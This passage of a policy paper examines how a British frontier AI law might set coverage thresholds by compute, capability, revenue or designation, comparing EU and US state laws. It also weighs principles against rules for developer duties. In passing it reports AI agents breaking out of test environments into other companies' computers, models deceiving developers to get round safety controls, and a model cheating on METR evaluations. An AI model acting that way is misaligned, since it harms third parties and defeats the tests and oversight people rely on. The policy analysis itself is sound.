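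A relative threshold suits the search for new abilities at the frontier, but a fixed or falling threshold is better for abilities that are dangerous no matter who has them. A statute could use both, with a fixed threshold for notification and incident reports and a relative one for expensive tests. It should also keep a model covered after the relative threshold rises above it, at least while people still use the model. Otherwise the developer could stop monitoring it just when criminals had learned how to exploit it.

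### Who may change the figure

A compute threshold won't help if it goes out of date before anyone is allowed to change it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) complains that Congress can take several years to act, during which AI may change beyond recognition. Britain has already gone more than two years without introducing a bill. If a British threshold could be changed only by another Act, it would probably stay at its original level for a long time.

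California nevertheless left the decision with its legislature. An early version of the 2025 law would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators removed that power to satisfy opponents, and the state's Department of Technology will instead recommend changes in a yearly report, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly (2025). The department can report that the 10^26 threshold is obsolete, but a majority of legislators must agree to change it.

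By contrast, California's vetoed 2024 bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, would have had a state agency set the thresholds from 2027. If the agency missed the deadline, the definition in the statute would have continued to apply until the agency set its own. That is a sensible precaution, since a new regulator may be short of staff and a developer might otherwise argue that it had no duties yet. A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, also starts from 10^26 but would let a commission adjust the threshold.

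In the EU, the European Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law. This is quicker than amending the AI Act, and elected politicians keep a veto because the European Parliament and the member states' governments have a period in which they can block the change. But the Commission may not use this power. Mondaq still gave the threshold as 10^25 in its comparison with the Illinois law of July 2026, by which time Kumar and Manning's forecast implied that about 60 models had passed it.

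President Trump's administration gave its officials even more freedom. Mondaq reports that a recent executive order on voluntary oversight of frontier models set no compute threshold and left the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models it covered. The director can respond to secret evidence about what a model can do, which no legislature could debate in public. But a company cannot work out for itself whether the order applies, though this matters less while the scheme is voluntary.

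Opponents of regulation dislike powers to change the threshold because a hostile official could use them to cover almost anyone. Two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes an early critic who accepted that the bill would not destroy open-source AI but condemned it because "the regulator could move the thresholds". Mowshowitz found this exasperating. He thinks no law can deal with catastrophic risks and also promise never to restrict anyone's open model.

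He is right about the extreme demand, but the milder worry is fair. Someone deciding whether to invest in a small AI company would want to know that a ministerial order will not turn it into a frontier developer. A statute can provide some assurance without fixing the threshold permanently. It could set a floor, such as 10^25 FLOP, that only a new Act could lower, and require several months' notice before any reduction in the threshold.

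In Britain, the obvious arrangement would be to set the first threshold in the Act and let ministers change it by regulations, after taking published advice from the regulator or AISI. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses would have to approve any change but could not amend it. Ministers would answer for the decision, and the advice would show whether they had a technical reason for it. Letting the regulator decide alone would be faster, but an unelected body would then decide who was subject to its own rules. That may be acceptable if the rules only require companies to file a report, but it is harder to justify if the regulator can stop a company from releasing its product.

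### The dispute over 10^25

Where to set the threshold became a public dispute in the United States in late 2026. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework for federal regulation that Anthropic had published that June. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic wanted the government to review these criteria at least once a year. It expected the compute needed for a dangerous model to fall, and proposed eventually switching to thresholds based on capability.

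David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a draft bill in a 17 October post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He claimed that Anthropic had written the draft and that it was circulating in Congress. He said some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to "true frontier companies", but argued that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

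On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined five principles for legislation, which included speed limits on recursive self-improvement as well as the risk assessments and outside checks described earlier. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. A company facing a rule this demanding would care much more about where the threshold is set than one that only had to file paperwork.

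Sacks replied the same day that the frontier was roughly 10^27, about a hundred times the proposed 10^25, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He argued that smaller firms and independent developers would have to pay for safeguards meant for much more advanced systems, and that rich companies could afford them more easily.

However, the objection applies much more to a bill with only a compute threshold than to Anthropic's June framework. A start-up could cross 10^25 FLOP with a few million dollars' worth of rented chips, but under the framework it would remain exempt until it also had $500 million in AI revenue or a billion-dollar research budget. No independent developer is close to either figure. Sacks was largely right about start-ups if the draft dropped this financial test, and wrong if it kept it. Neither 24/7 Wall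 St. nor EconoTimes reports whether the draft includes such a test. The claim that Anthropic wrote the draft is also Sacks's own.

His word "eventually" is harder to dismiss. Chips get cheaper, and AI revenue may grow until $500 million is ordinary for a software company. A law with fixed thresholds could cover many such companies within a decade. Anthropic's yearly review is meant to prevent this, but it can do so only if the reviewers are willing to raise the money thresholds as well as lower the compute threshold.

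Sacks's estimate of 10^27 is plausible for the largest runs. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was two models above that level by the end of 2026. But 10^27 would make a poor threshold, because a law that began there might cover only two models worldwide, or none, and would not cover a model trained with half as much compute and better methods.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, added that most Claude models of 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, which would be a problem for the state laws as well. The claim is unverified, and outsiders could not check it without Anthropic's records. If it is true, a leading company has been training most of its models with well below the compute that Sacks called the frontier. Each of these models may have used a tenth of the compute of the largest runs elsewhere and still competed with the models those runs produced.

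Anthropic would probably still be subject to the laws of California, New York and Illinois. California's definition makes a company a frontier developer once it has trained, or started to train, one model above 10^26 FLOP, and "most" suggests that at least one Claude model had exceeded that threshold. However, as the National Law Review summarises the Californian law, a developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A Claude model that used 8 × 10^25 FLOP would not be a frontier model, so Anthropic could release it without that report, however capable it was.

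The answer also depends on which compute McCandlish was counting. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* points out that California's total includes compute for later fine-tuning and other modifications. Suppose Anthropic used 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The model would be below the threshold if only pre-training counted, but its total of 1.1 × 10^26 would put it above. A company that builds each model on the previous one may have to keep adding to the total. If McCandlish meant pre-training alone, some of the models he had in mind could be covered after all.

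His claim strengthens the case for a 10^25 threshold in a law with light duties, such as the incident reports and access for AISI that Britain could introduce first. It gives much weaker support for a waiting period on every model above that level. One company's unpublished figures also cannot show how many other capable models fall between 10^25 and 10^26. A British regulator could find out by asking companies to notify it of models in that range.

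The Californian law may have missed the summer's break-ins by AI agents because of its definition of a reportable incident as well as its compute threshold. CalMatters explains that developers need to report only incidents that involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe, which an intrusion into another company's computers usually does not. The National Law Review also lists cases where a model deceives its developer to get round safety controls, so some escapes might qualify. Even if California had set its threshold at 10^25, most of the break-ins would still have gone unreported under the existing definition. In November a panel appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state widen the definition and cut the normal reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, CalMatters reports. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that legislators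 would have to approve the changes.

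## Thresholds based on capability, company size and official designation

In February 2024 Britain's DSIT proposed "dynamic thresholds" that could change quickly as AI developed. The first ones might use forecasts of a model's capabilities based on two proxies, training compute and capability benchmarking, which means testing models in areas where great ability would bring great risk. DSIT thought that together these predicted capability "reasonably well", at least for now, though the law might need a range of thresholds. It suggested no figures, and its phrase "a combination of two proxies" does not make clear whether a model would have to exceed both thresholds or only one.

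### Joining two tests with "and" or "or"

A compound threshold that uses "and" covers only models that exceed every part of it. One that uses "or" covers any model that exceeds at least one part. For compute and capability, the results are:

| Model | "And" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|
| High compute, dangerous ability | Covers it | Covers it |
| High compute, no dangerous ability | Leaves it out | Covers it |
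| Low compute, dangerous ability | Leaves it out | Covers it |
| Low compute, no dangerous ability | Leaves it out | Leaves it out |

Suppose, using invented figures, that a compute threshold catches 80 percent of dangerous models and 20 percent of harmless ones, while a capability test catches 90 percent and 10 percent. If their errors are independent, a rule that requires a model to meet both criteria catches 72 percent of the dangerous models (0.8 × 0.9) and 2 percent of the harmless ones (0.2 × 0.1). A rule that requires either one catches 98 percent and 28 percent. With 10 dangerous models and 200 harmless ones, requiring both would miss about three dangerous models, and requiring either would cover 56 harmless ones. In practice the errors are probably related, because testers are likely to pay less attention to a cheap model from an unknown company.

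Both versions also have a practical problem. Under "or", a developer with little compute cannot know whether the law applies until someone has tested its model, so even small companies might have to pay for tests. Under "and", no duty can begin until the test results arrive, which is too late for a rule that requires developers to protect the model from theft during training.

A law can avoid much of this by using compute to select which models to test, then using the test results to select which need stronger safeguards, as Heim and Koessler recommended. It would still need another way to find dangerous models that fall below the compute threshold.

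### Capability and risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives compute, capability and risk different roles, with compute serving only as a first filter. A capability threshold is an ability, such as giving useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, that requires the developer to add safeguards before going further. Capability is a better guide to danger than compute, but harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it, and how well society has prepared.

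A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given severity. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For a member of the public, Britain's nuclear regulator considers an annual risk of death from an operating plant unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For risks in between, operators in many industries must keep making improvements until the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

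Risk thresholds would let a government measure cyber-attacks and biological weapons on the same scale, such as expected deaths, and avoid tolerating far more danger from one than from the other. They would also make it harder for companies to see a risk estimate first and then decide that the risk was acceptable. But Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the basis for deciding whether a company may release a model, and a strict limit would give the company a reason to produce a low estimate. They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which would then guide most decisions.

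For example, suppose ten criminal groups try to shut down a power grid each year, each with a 1 percent chance of success, and the government tolerates at most 0.05 additional successful attacks a year, or one every twenty years. If all ten groups use the model, the most it can be allowed to raise each group's chance is half a percentage point (10 × 0.005 = 0.05). Testers would look for the level of ability that gives this much help and set the capability threshold there. If fifty groups were trying, the permitted increase would be a tenth of a percentage point.

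The right threshold therefore depends on the number of attackers, which testing the model cannot reveal. Koessler and colleagues complain that companies mostly ask whether a capability could cause great harm and give too little weight to how likely that harm is. As a result, thresholds can be too strict when few people have the means or desire to attack, or too lax when a company underestimates how many do.

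Californian law already uses capability thresholds, but lets companies write them. The California Legislature's text requires large frontier developers to explain how they define and assess the thresholds they use to identify abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law's scope depends instead on compute and revenue. This division is sensible while capability tests are immature, because a poor test can be replaced without changing who is subject to the law. However, two companies may set very different thresholds for the same danger.

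### What a test can show

AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. In a typical exercise, testers might give the model an ordinary employee's account and ask it to copy a protected database. The model would have to find other machines, obtain passwords and get past several layers of security. The testers would record how far it got and how often it completed the whole attack.

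A statute might set the threshold at completing the attack in half of all attempts. If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent, so the model could be above or below the threshold. If it succeeds in 30 of 100, the interval narrows to about 21 to 40 percent, and the testers can be fairly confident that it is below. But 100 long attacks take ten times as much computation as ten, and the regulator may want to repeat them for every important version of the model.

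Failure is also harder to interpret than success. If a model completes the attack, testers know it can do so on that network, though a real network may have staff who notice the intruder. A model that fails may only have needed more time or better tools. Testers can reduce this doubt by trying hard to bring out the model's abilities, but they cannot rule out that a more patient criminal would do better.

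Cheating can make a model's score ambiguous. In 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measured the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The result was 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. A law with a threshold of 40 hours would have covered the model on the two higher figures but not on the lowest.

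No way of scoring such attempts is obviously right for a law. Counting cheating as failure lowers a model's score the more it cheats, which might exempt the sort of model that worries regulators, while counting it as success may credit the model with skills it does not have. A regulator could publish its scoring rule in advance and report cheating separately, but a sharp legal boundary would still be hard to defend when the same model's score can vary more than twentyfold.

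Capability test results also come late. Developers can test a model during training, but its abilities keep changing until training ends. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can hardly follow rules on training data if it learns only after release that they apply. Thieves may also steal a dangerous model before testing is finished.

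Relying on test results alone can discourage testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that developers would have an incentive not to investigate dangerous properties if finding one brought them under the law. They also argue that the main purpose of such a law, at least for now, is to find out what the dangers are, so whether it applies should not depend on already knowing them. This objection is strong against a capability threshold that decides whether a developer has any duties at all. It is much weaker if another measure already requires the developer to test its models, especially if AISI or another outside body runs some of the tests.

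### Regulating the company

In a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment in July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of models. Their sample clause would cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to do so in the current one. They offered the figure only as an illustration, and suggested that a law could count spending on compute instead. They estimated that five to ten American companies were producing frontier systems.

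Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that training compute was becoming a worse guide to what models could do. OpenAI's o3-mini matched its full-size o1 model in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 appeared, and they thought it unlikely that the smaller model had crossed 10^26 FLOP. A threshold based on spending would cover OpenAI however it achieved its results. They also expected leading companies to change more slowly than their models, so lawmakers would need to revise the threshold less often. They thought lawmakers would find a research budget easier to follow than a new training method.

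They also point to dangers that do not come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a secret training method that would let a foreign government build its own powerful models, or it might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. One might be a skilled autonomous agent with no knowledge of how to make biological weapons, while the other is much weaker but has dangerous biological data. A rule based on assessing each model separately might not cover what the two could do together.

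Company-wide rules would also make it less important to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and retrain their models, so demanding a full report after every small change would be absurd. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a covered company report regularly on any major new abilities it has found, and separately before decisions that might greatly increase capability or risk. The 2026 break-ins strengthen the case for company-wide rules, because the agents were not yet on sale. A company-wide duty to contain agents during tests would apply regardless of the model's compute.

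They compare this with American finance, where many rules depend on the size of the institution because its products change quickly and a failure in its processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. A drug company, by contrast, spends years developing a drug that changes little after it leaves the factory, so regulators can usefully approve the drug itself. AI models seem closer to financial products, since developers keep updating them and attackers keep finding new ways to misuse them.

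A company could try to avoid the threshold by dividing its research between subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already deal with similar tricks in banking, employment and bankruptcy law, and that evasion would be obvious among so few companies. This is probably right, but their test would create other difficulties. The sample clause covers work on models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", a phrase lawyers could dispute for years. A company like Google would also have to decide how to count engineers who work on both AI and its search engine. These disputes could decide whether the threshold applies to a company spending about $1 billion a year, though they would hardly matter for one spending $10 billion.

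A more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend much less. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company-wide rules might then be inadequate, though they think the leading companies would still need them. They admit they have no very good answer for the other companies. Strict limits on who could possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation, so they put more hope in strengthening critical infrastructure against attack.

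### From SB 1047 to the state laws

SB 1047, the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, set two conditions that both had to be met. At first it relied only on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and critics objected that falling costs would bring in more and more companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan recount that legislators then added a second condition, that the training compute must cost at least $100 million. For modified models, Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gives a threshold of $10 million in spending by the company that made the changes.

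The cost condition would have made the law narrower over time. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, $100 million buys 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, $100 million would buy about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP after 2.1 years and 5.7 × 10^26 after 4.2 years. The condition would have protected small companies, but it would also have let developers train increasingly capable models without being covered.

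Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) argued that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system.

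The first complaint supports covering more models, and the second is close to the case for regulating uses. A law that addressed both might have been broader than the one he rejected. His call for more evidence about how AI was developing was more convincing, though he also said that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

He asked three experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a report on the subject. Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote the report published in June 2025, advised legislators to start with a rule's purpose. If the aim is to protect start-ups, the number of employees or revenue may be a suitable measure. Test results make more sense for preventing misuse, and the number of users for preventing widespread disruption. Legislators should then check when a company can know the result, how hard it is to measure,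 and whether outsiders can verify it.

Bommasani and colleagues cautioned against thresholds based on general measures of company size, because a small organisation could build an influential and potentially risky model, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown. OpenAI and Anthropic also had relatively few employees. A large company in another industry might meet the threshold while only experimenting with AI. The researchers also opposed using compute alone and thought it might work best as a first filter that is easy to apply. For many safety rules, they preferred tests of risk and measures of a model's impact, but they doubted whether existing tests were trustworthy enough.

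Newsom signed California's present law, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It restored the 10^26 FLOP threshold without the cost condition and divided the developers of models above it into two tiers. The heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue from any kind of business counts, as does the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. A small AI laboratory inside a big group is therefore in the upper tier, and a developer cannot avoid that tier by moving its sales to a subsidiary. A developer whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2026 would enter the upper tier in January 2027.

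Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as sharing a core template. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same two tiers and repeats most of California's definitions almost word for word. All three laws also apply to developers based elsewhere if people in the state can use their models, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, so in principle they cover any major frontier developer.

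The state laws follow only part of the expert report's advice. They apply only to companies that train a frontier model, so a supermarket chain that experiments with a small model is exempt, however high its revenue. A small developer with an efficient model is also exempt, which the legislature knew when it chose to wait. Revenue can also be a misleading measure of a young company's size. A start-up with $3 billion from investors and $100 million in sales could spend enough on research to meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's test while remaining in California's lower tier.

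The laws also don't regulate everything a covered company does. Many of their duties don't apply to its models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, which may include most Claude models if Sam McCandlish is right. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a possible remedy, in which a company that trains one large model comes under the law and the duties then cover all its risky activities.

California's yearly review could at least improve the definitions. The state's Department of Technology must consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These are essentially the same three practical questions as in the expert report. Compute and revenue do better on them than capability tests, which come late and are complicated even when they measure the danger more directly.

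### Designation by the European Commission

The EU's AI Act formally bases its systemic-risk category on capability. A general-purpose model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Center for Data Innovation notes that this definition contains no fixed figure. The 10^25 compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has such capabilities.

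The European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, compute, test results and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. This could help the Commission identify a model that shows only moderate dangerous abilities in tests but is so widely used that a fault would disrupt thousands of companies at once.

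Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can then argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For example, a company might use 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model in sixty languages because it needs the extra compute for languages with little written text. Tests might show that the model is far behind the leading models in coding, biology and independent action. If the Commission rejects this evidence as insufficient, the model keeps its systemic-risk status.

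The two routes put the burden of proof on different parties. Above 10^25 FLOP, the developer has to show why its model should be exempt. Below that threshold, the Commission has to build a case for including the model. The Commission may not know that the model exists, because the developer has no duty to notify it. The scientific panel can help, but only if its experts hear about the model and can test it. Once a model is designated, its developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

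Designation makes the law less predictable for small companies. Sacks's complaint about Silicon Valley suggests that any power to widen the law's scope would do the same. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would reduce the problem. Britain's first designations in finance took a year and a half. A similar delay would make the power nearly useless for AI models, many of which have successors within months. A British frontier law would need a faster procedure, perhaps with temporary duties on the developer while it challenged the decision.

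### Four developers compared

Four hypothetical developers illustrate the differences between these thresholds. The first is a large laboratory that sells access to its models around the world. The second is a small firm that has found an unusually efficient way to train a model for cyber-security. The third is based in Asia and lets anyone download its general-purpose model. The fourth is an established software company that downloads this open-weight model and trains it further to find weaknesses in computer networks.

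| | Large laboratory | Small firm | Open-weight developer abroad | Fine-tuning firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Adds 6 × 10^24 |
| Cost of that compute | $210 million | $5.6 million | $84 million | $4.2 million |
| Yearly revenue | $20 billion | $40 million | $300 million | $2 billion |
| Yearly AI research spending | $10 billion | $60 million | $400 million | $50 million |
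| Dangerous cyber ability in tests | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The costs are based on Heim and Koessler's rental price. The next table shows which tests would cover each developer, assuming that all four models are general-purpose and available in Europe and the three American states, and that the two British versions use a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

| Test | Large laboratory | Small firm | Open-weight developer abroad | Fine-tuning firm |
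|---|---|---|---|---|
| British version with "and" | Yes | No | No | Only if the original training counts |
| British version with "or" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Capability alone | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Research spending above $1 billion | Yes | No | No | No |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes | No | No, because training cost less than $100 million | No |
| California, New York and Illinois | Upper tier | No | Lower tier | Probably not |
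| EU compute presumption | Yes, unless rebutted | No | Yes, unless rebutted | No |
| EU designation | Unnecessary | Possible | Unnecessary | Doubtful |

Every test covers the large laboratory, so the choice between them matters much more for the other three. If Britain mainly wants to supervise the companies at the frontier, a threshold based on research spending would be enough and would exclude the others. If it wants to find dangerous models wherever they appear, spending and compute are both poor measures.

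A law might need a power of designation to cover the small firm. Its model used less than a tenth of the compute needed to fall under the American laws, and its revenue is tiny. A capability threshold would cover it in theory, but someone would first have to test the model. With a power of designation, the government could act on a warning from AISI or an independent researcher without making every start-up pay for tests. Designation should not be hard to justify if the firm's model can break into well-defended networks.

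The EU and the American states would cover the open-weight developer because of its compute. Its revenue would keep it in the states' lower tier unless it belonged to a large group, whose revenue would move it to the upper tier. A capability threshold would exempt the model as released because its test results were harmless, but other people can add abilities that the developer left out to their own copies. Testing such a model should therefore include some further training, to see how easily it becomes dangerous.

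The fine-tuning firm does that training, yet most of the tests don't cover it. It uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is only 5 percent of the original compute and far below the third that would make it responsible as a provider under the European Commission's guidance. Pistillo and Villalobos's 15 percent rule wouldn't cover it either. California counts both original training and later fine-tuning towards its frontier model threshold, so the modified model appears to qualify. But the state's definition of a frontier developer also requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold, and the fine-tuning firm has used far less. Illinois words this requirement differently, which makes it slightly easier to argue that the firm is covered.

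There are good reasons to exclude most firms that fine-tune other companies' models. Thousands of them do so to answer customers or summarise documents, and few could meaningfully assess catastrophic risk. A capability threshold could still apply to anyone who deliberately trained a model for a listed dangerous ability, such as autonomous cyber-attack. A firm doing this would know what it was trying to build, so it could not reasonably claim to be surprised that the law applied. The law would be much harder to enforce against a hobbyist who did the same thing anonymously.

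## What the law would require of developers

A frontier law could set a principle, such as requiring the developers it covers to keep the risk of severe harm acceptably low, or a rule, such as requiring them to report an incident within 72 hours. Compliance with the reporting rule is easy to check. Most laws contain both principles and rules, so the drafters have to decide how specific each duty should be.

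### Principles first, rules later

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) compare a motorway speed limit of 70 miles per hour with an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed. A driver knows in advance that 68 is legal, and a camera can enforce the limit. But the limit allows 68 in fog, where it may be reckless, and forbids 75 on an empty road, where it may be harmless. The instruction suits both situations better, but someone has to judge each case, and the driver may find out only afterwards that a court considers his speed unreasonable.

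Rules also give companies little reason to invent better safety measures, and some reason to look for loopholes. Schuett and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose diesel cars detected official emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them than on the road. Principles are harder to evade this way and go out of date more slowly. But they cost more to enforce, and a company willing to take risks may do less than a cautious one.

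A specific rule makes most sense when regulators understand a risk well and know what reduces it. In 2024 Schuett and colleagues thought very few risks from frontier AI met both conditions. They advised governments to begin with broad principles, supervise closely how developers applied them, and quickly build the regulator's expertise. Governments could add specific rules as good practice emerged. A few such rules could apply from the start, such as one listing the information developers must report about their models.

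An Act of Parliament could state only the duty, leaving regulations to explain it and voluntary standards to describe particular tests. Britain may soon have some material for these standards, since AISI is expected to publish proposed international technical standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, according to IBTimes UK. Schuett and colleagues warn that even standards can become too specific too early.

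Their advice depends on seven assumptions:

- Risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are new.
- Developers are in the best position to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators lack expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's precautions more easily than they can write detailed rules.
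- Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

Most of these assumptions still look right in late 2026, but the fourth doesn't clearly favour either rules or principles. Schuett and colleagues admit that a company with poor incentives might interpret a principle to suit itself, or follow a rule to the letter and miss its purpose. The sixth now seems doubtful for some risks. A regulator whose test results varied as widely as METR's did for GPT-5.6 Sol would struggle to judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate. The last assumption holds for Google, but less obviously for a small company that has just passed a compute threshold.

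American nuclear regulation developed in the opposite direction. It began with specific requirements, which were burdensome but did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident, and the regulator began moving towards principles in the 1990s. Schuett and colleagues point out that the early nuclear regulators knew more than the industry did, because the US military had developed the technology first. AI regulators, by contrast, start with less knowledge than the companies. Britain is better placed than most countries because AISI has tested so many frontier models, so Britain might be ready to write some rules sooner.

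### One duty written in both styles

The difference is easier to see in a single duty, such as keeping AI agents inside their test environment. A drafter could write it in either of these ways:

- Principle: a developer must keep the risk that a model under test causes harm outside the test environment acceptably low.
- Rule: a developer must disconnect the test environment from the internet before testing a model's ability to carry out cyber-attacks.

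Suppose a developer gives an agent an ordinary programming task and lets it use the internet to download software. The agent finds a password that someone has left in public code. It logs in to a stranger's server, reads a list of files and leaves without damaging anything.

The developer has obeyed the rule, because this was not a test of cyber-attack. Parliament could extend the rule to every test, but the agent could no longer download software, which would make many useful tests impossible. Under the principle, the regulator would ask whether the developer should have expected the intrusion. In early 2026 the developer might have argued fairly convincingly that it could not have foreseen this. After the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer, the same argument would be weak, so the principle would have become stricter without being amended.

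The developer could still reply that the risk was acceptable because nobody was harmed. Its lawyers could make great use of the word "acceptably" unless somebody with authority had defined it.

For reporting incidents, a specific rule works better than a broad principle, because the regulator wants to hear about small intrusions before it can know which ones matter. A duty to report serious incidents promptly would let the developer decide that reading a list of files was not serious. A duty to report any unauthorised access to another organisation's computers within 72 hours of discovery would remove that discretion. After reading a few dozen reports, the regulator might know enough to add a rule on containment too, such as a list of safe ways to connect a test agent to the internet.

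### Duties before release

The EU's AI Act already combines broad duties with detailed guidance. Article 55 states the duties of developers of systemic-risk models in a few lines, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet them. A company that does not sign the code must show by other means that it complies. There is little public evidence of how well such duties work, because California's law is less than a year old and those of New York and Illinois have mostly not taken effect. The European duties are older, but the Commission could not fine companies for breaking them until August 2026.

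A developer's first duty could be to give notice of training. The AI Act's two-week notification rule is roughly similar, but California has no equivalent. A notice would give AISI time to assemble the right testers, though it would prevent nothing by itself. The duty also suits a precise rule, because Parliament can list what the notice must contain: the planned compute, the dates, the security arrangements and a person to contact. According to CalMatters, Governor Newsom's expert panel recommended that developers also disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. That figure would help a government see how close a company was to recursive self-improvement.

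The next duty is risk assessment. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models, including by deliberately trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Signatories of the code must always consider four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attack; and harmful manipulation. California leaves more to the company. A large developer must describe its own method of assessing catastrophic risk, follow it and publish a summary of the results, but the method may be lax.

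Developers assured British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that they would not release unsafe models. But the Society for Computers and Law reports that the companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. The committee wants ministers to decide which risks society should accept, using technical evidence from AISI. Parliament could then keep a broad duty without letting the companies define "acceptable".

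Schuett and colleagues suggest that a developer might have to submit a safety case before it deploys a new frontier system. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough. For a model with strong cyber capabilities, the developer might argue that its filters block nearly all malicious requests, that it would notice and suspend anyone who got past them, and that the remaining attackers would gain little. The regulator could look for the weakest step and ask, for example, how the developer knows that the filters work against people trying hard to defeat them. This format makes the company do the explaining, but a well-written case can still rely on a bad test.

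Companies keep changing their products, so the committee wants any material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use to require a new assessment. Reassessment would be reasonable if a developer gave an existing model control of other people's computers, but absurd after every small correction. The regulator would therefore have to give examples of material changes.

A developer should also protect a dangerous model from theft, which can spread it as thoroughly as publication. The AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the equipment that holds it. The code requires a company to state which attackers its defences are meant to stop, including outside criminals and disloyal employees. California requires a large developer to describe how it secures the parameters of unreleased models. These requirements are fairly close to principles, which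 is sensible because attackers change their methods. It is hard to know whether they work, because a company with no known thefts may be well defended, lucky or unaware of a theft.

### Outside evaluation

Outside evaluation has a better record than most of the other duties, although the best British evidence comes from voluntary testing, such as AISI's work on cheating. The EU's code generally calls for independent evaluators, with exceptions for models about as safe as one already assessed and for companies that cannot find qualified evaluators. California requires large developers only to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators.

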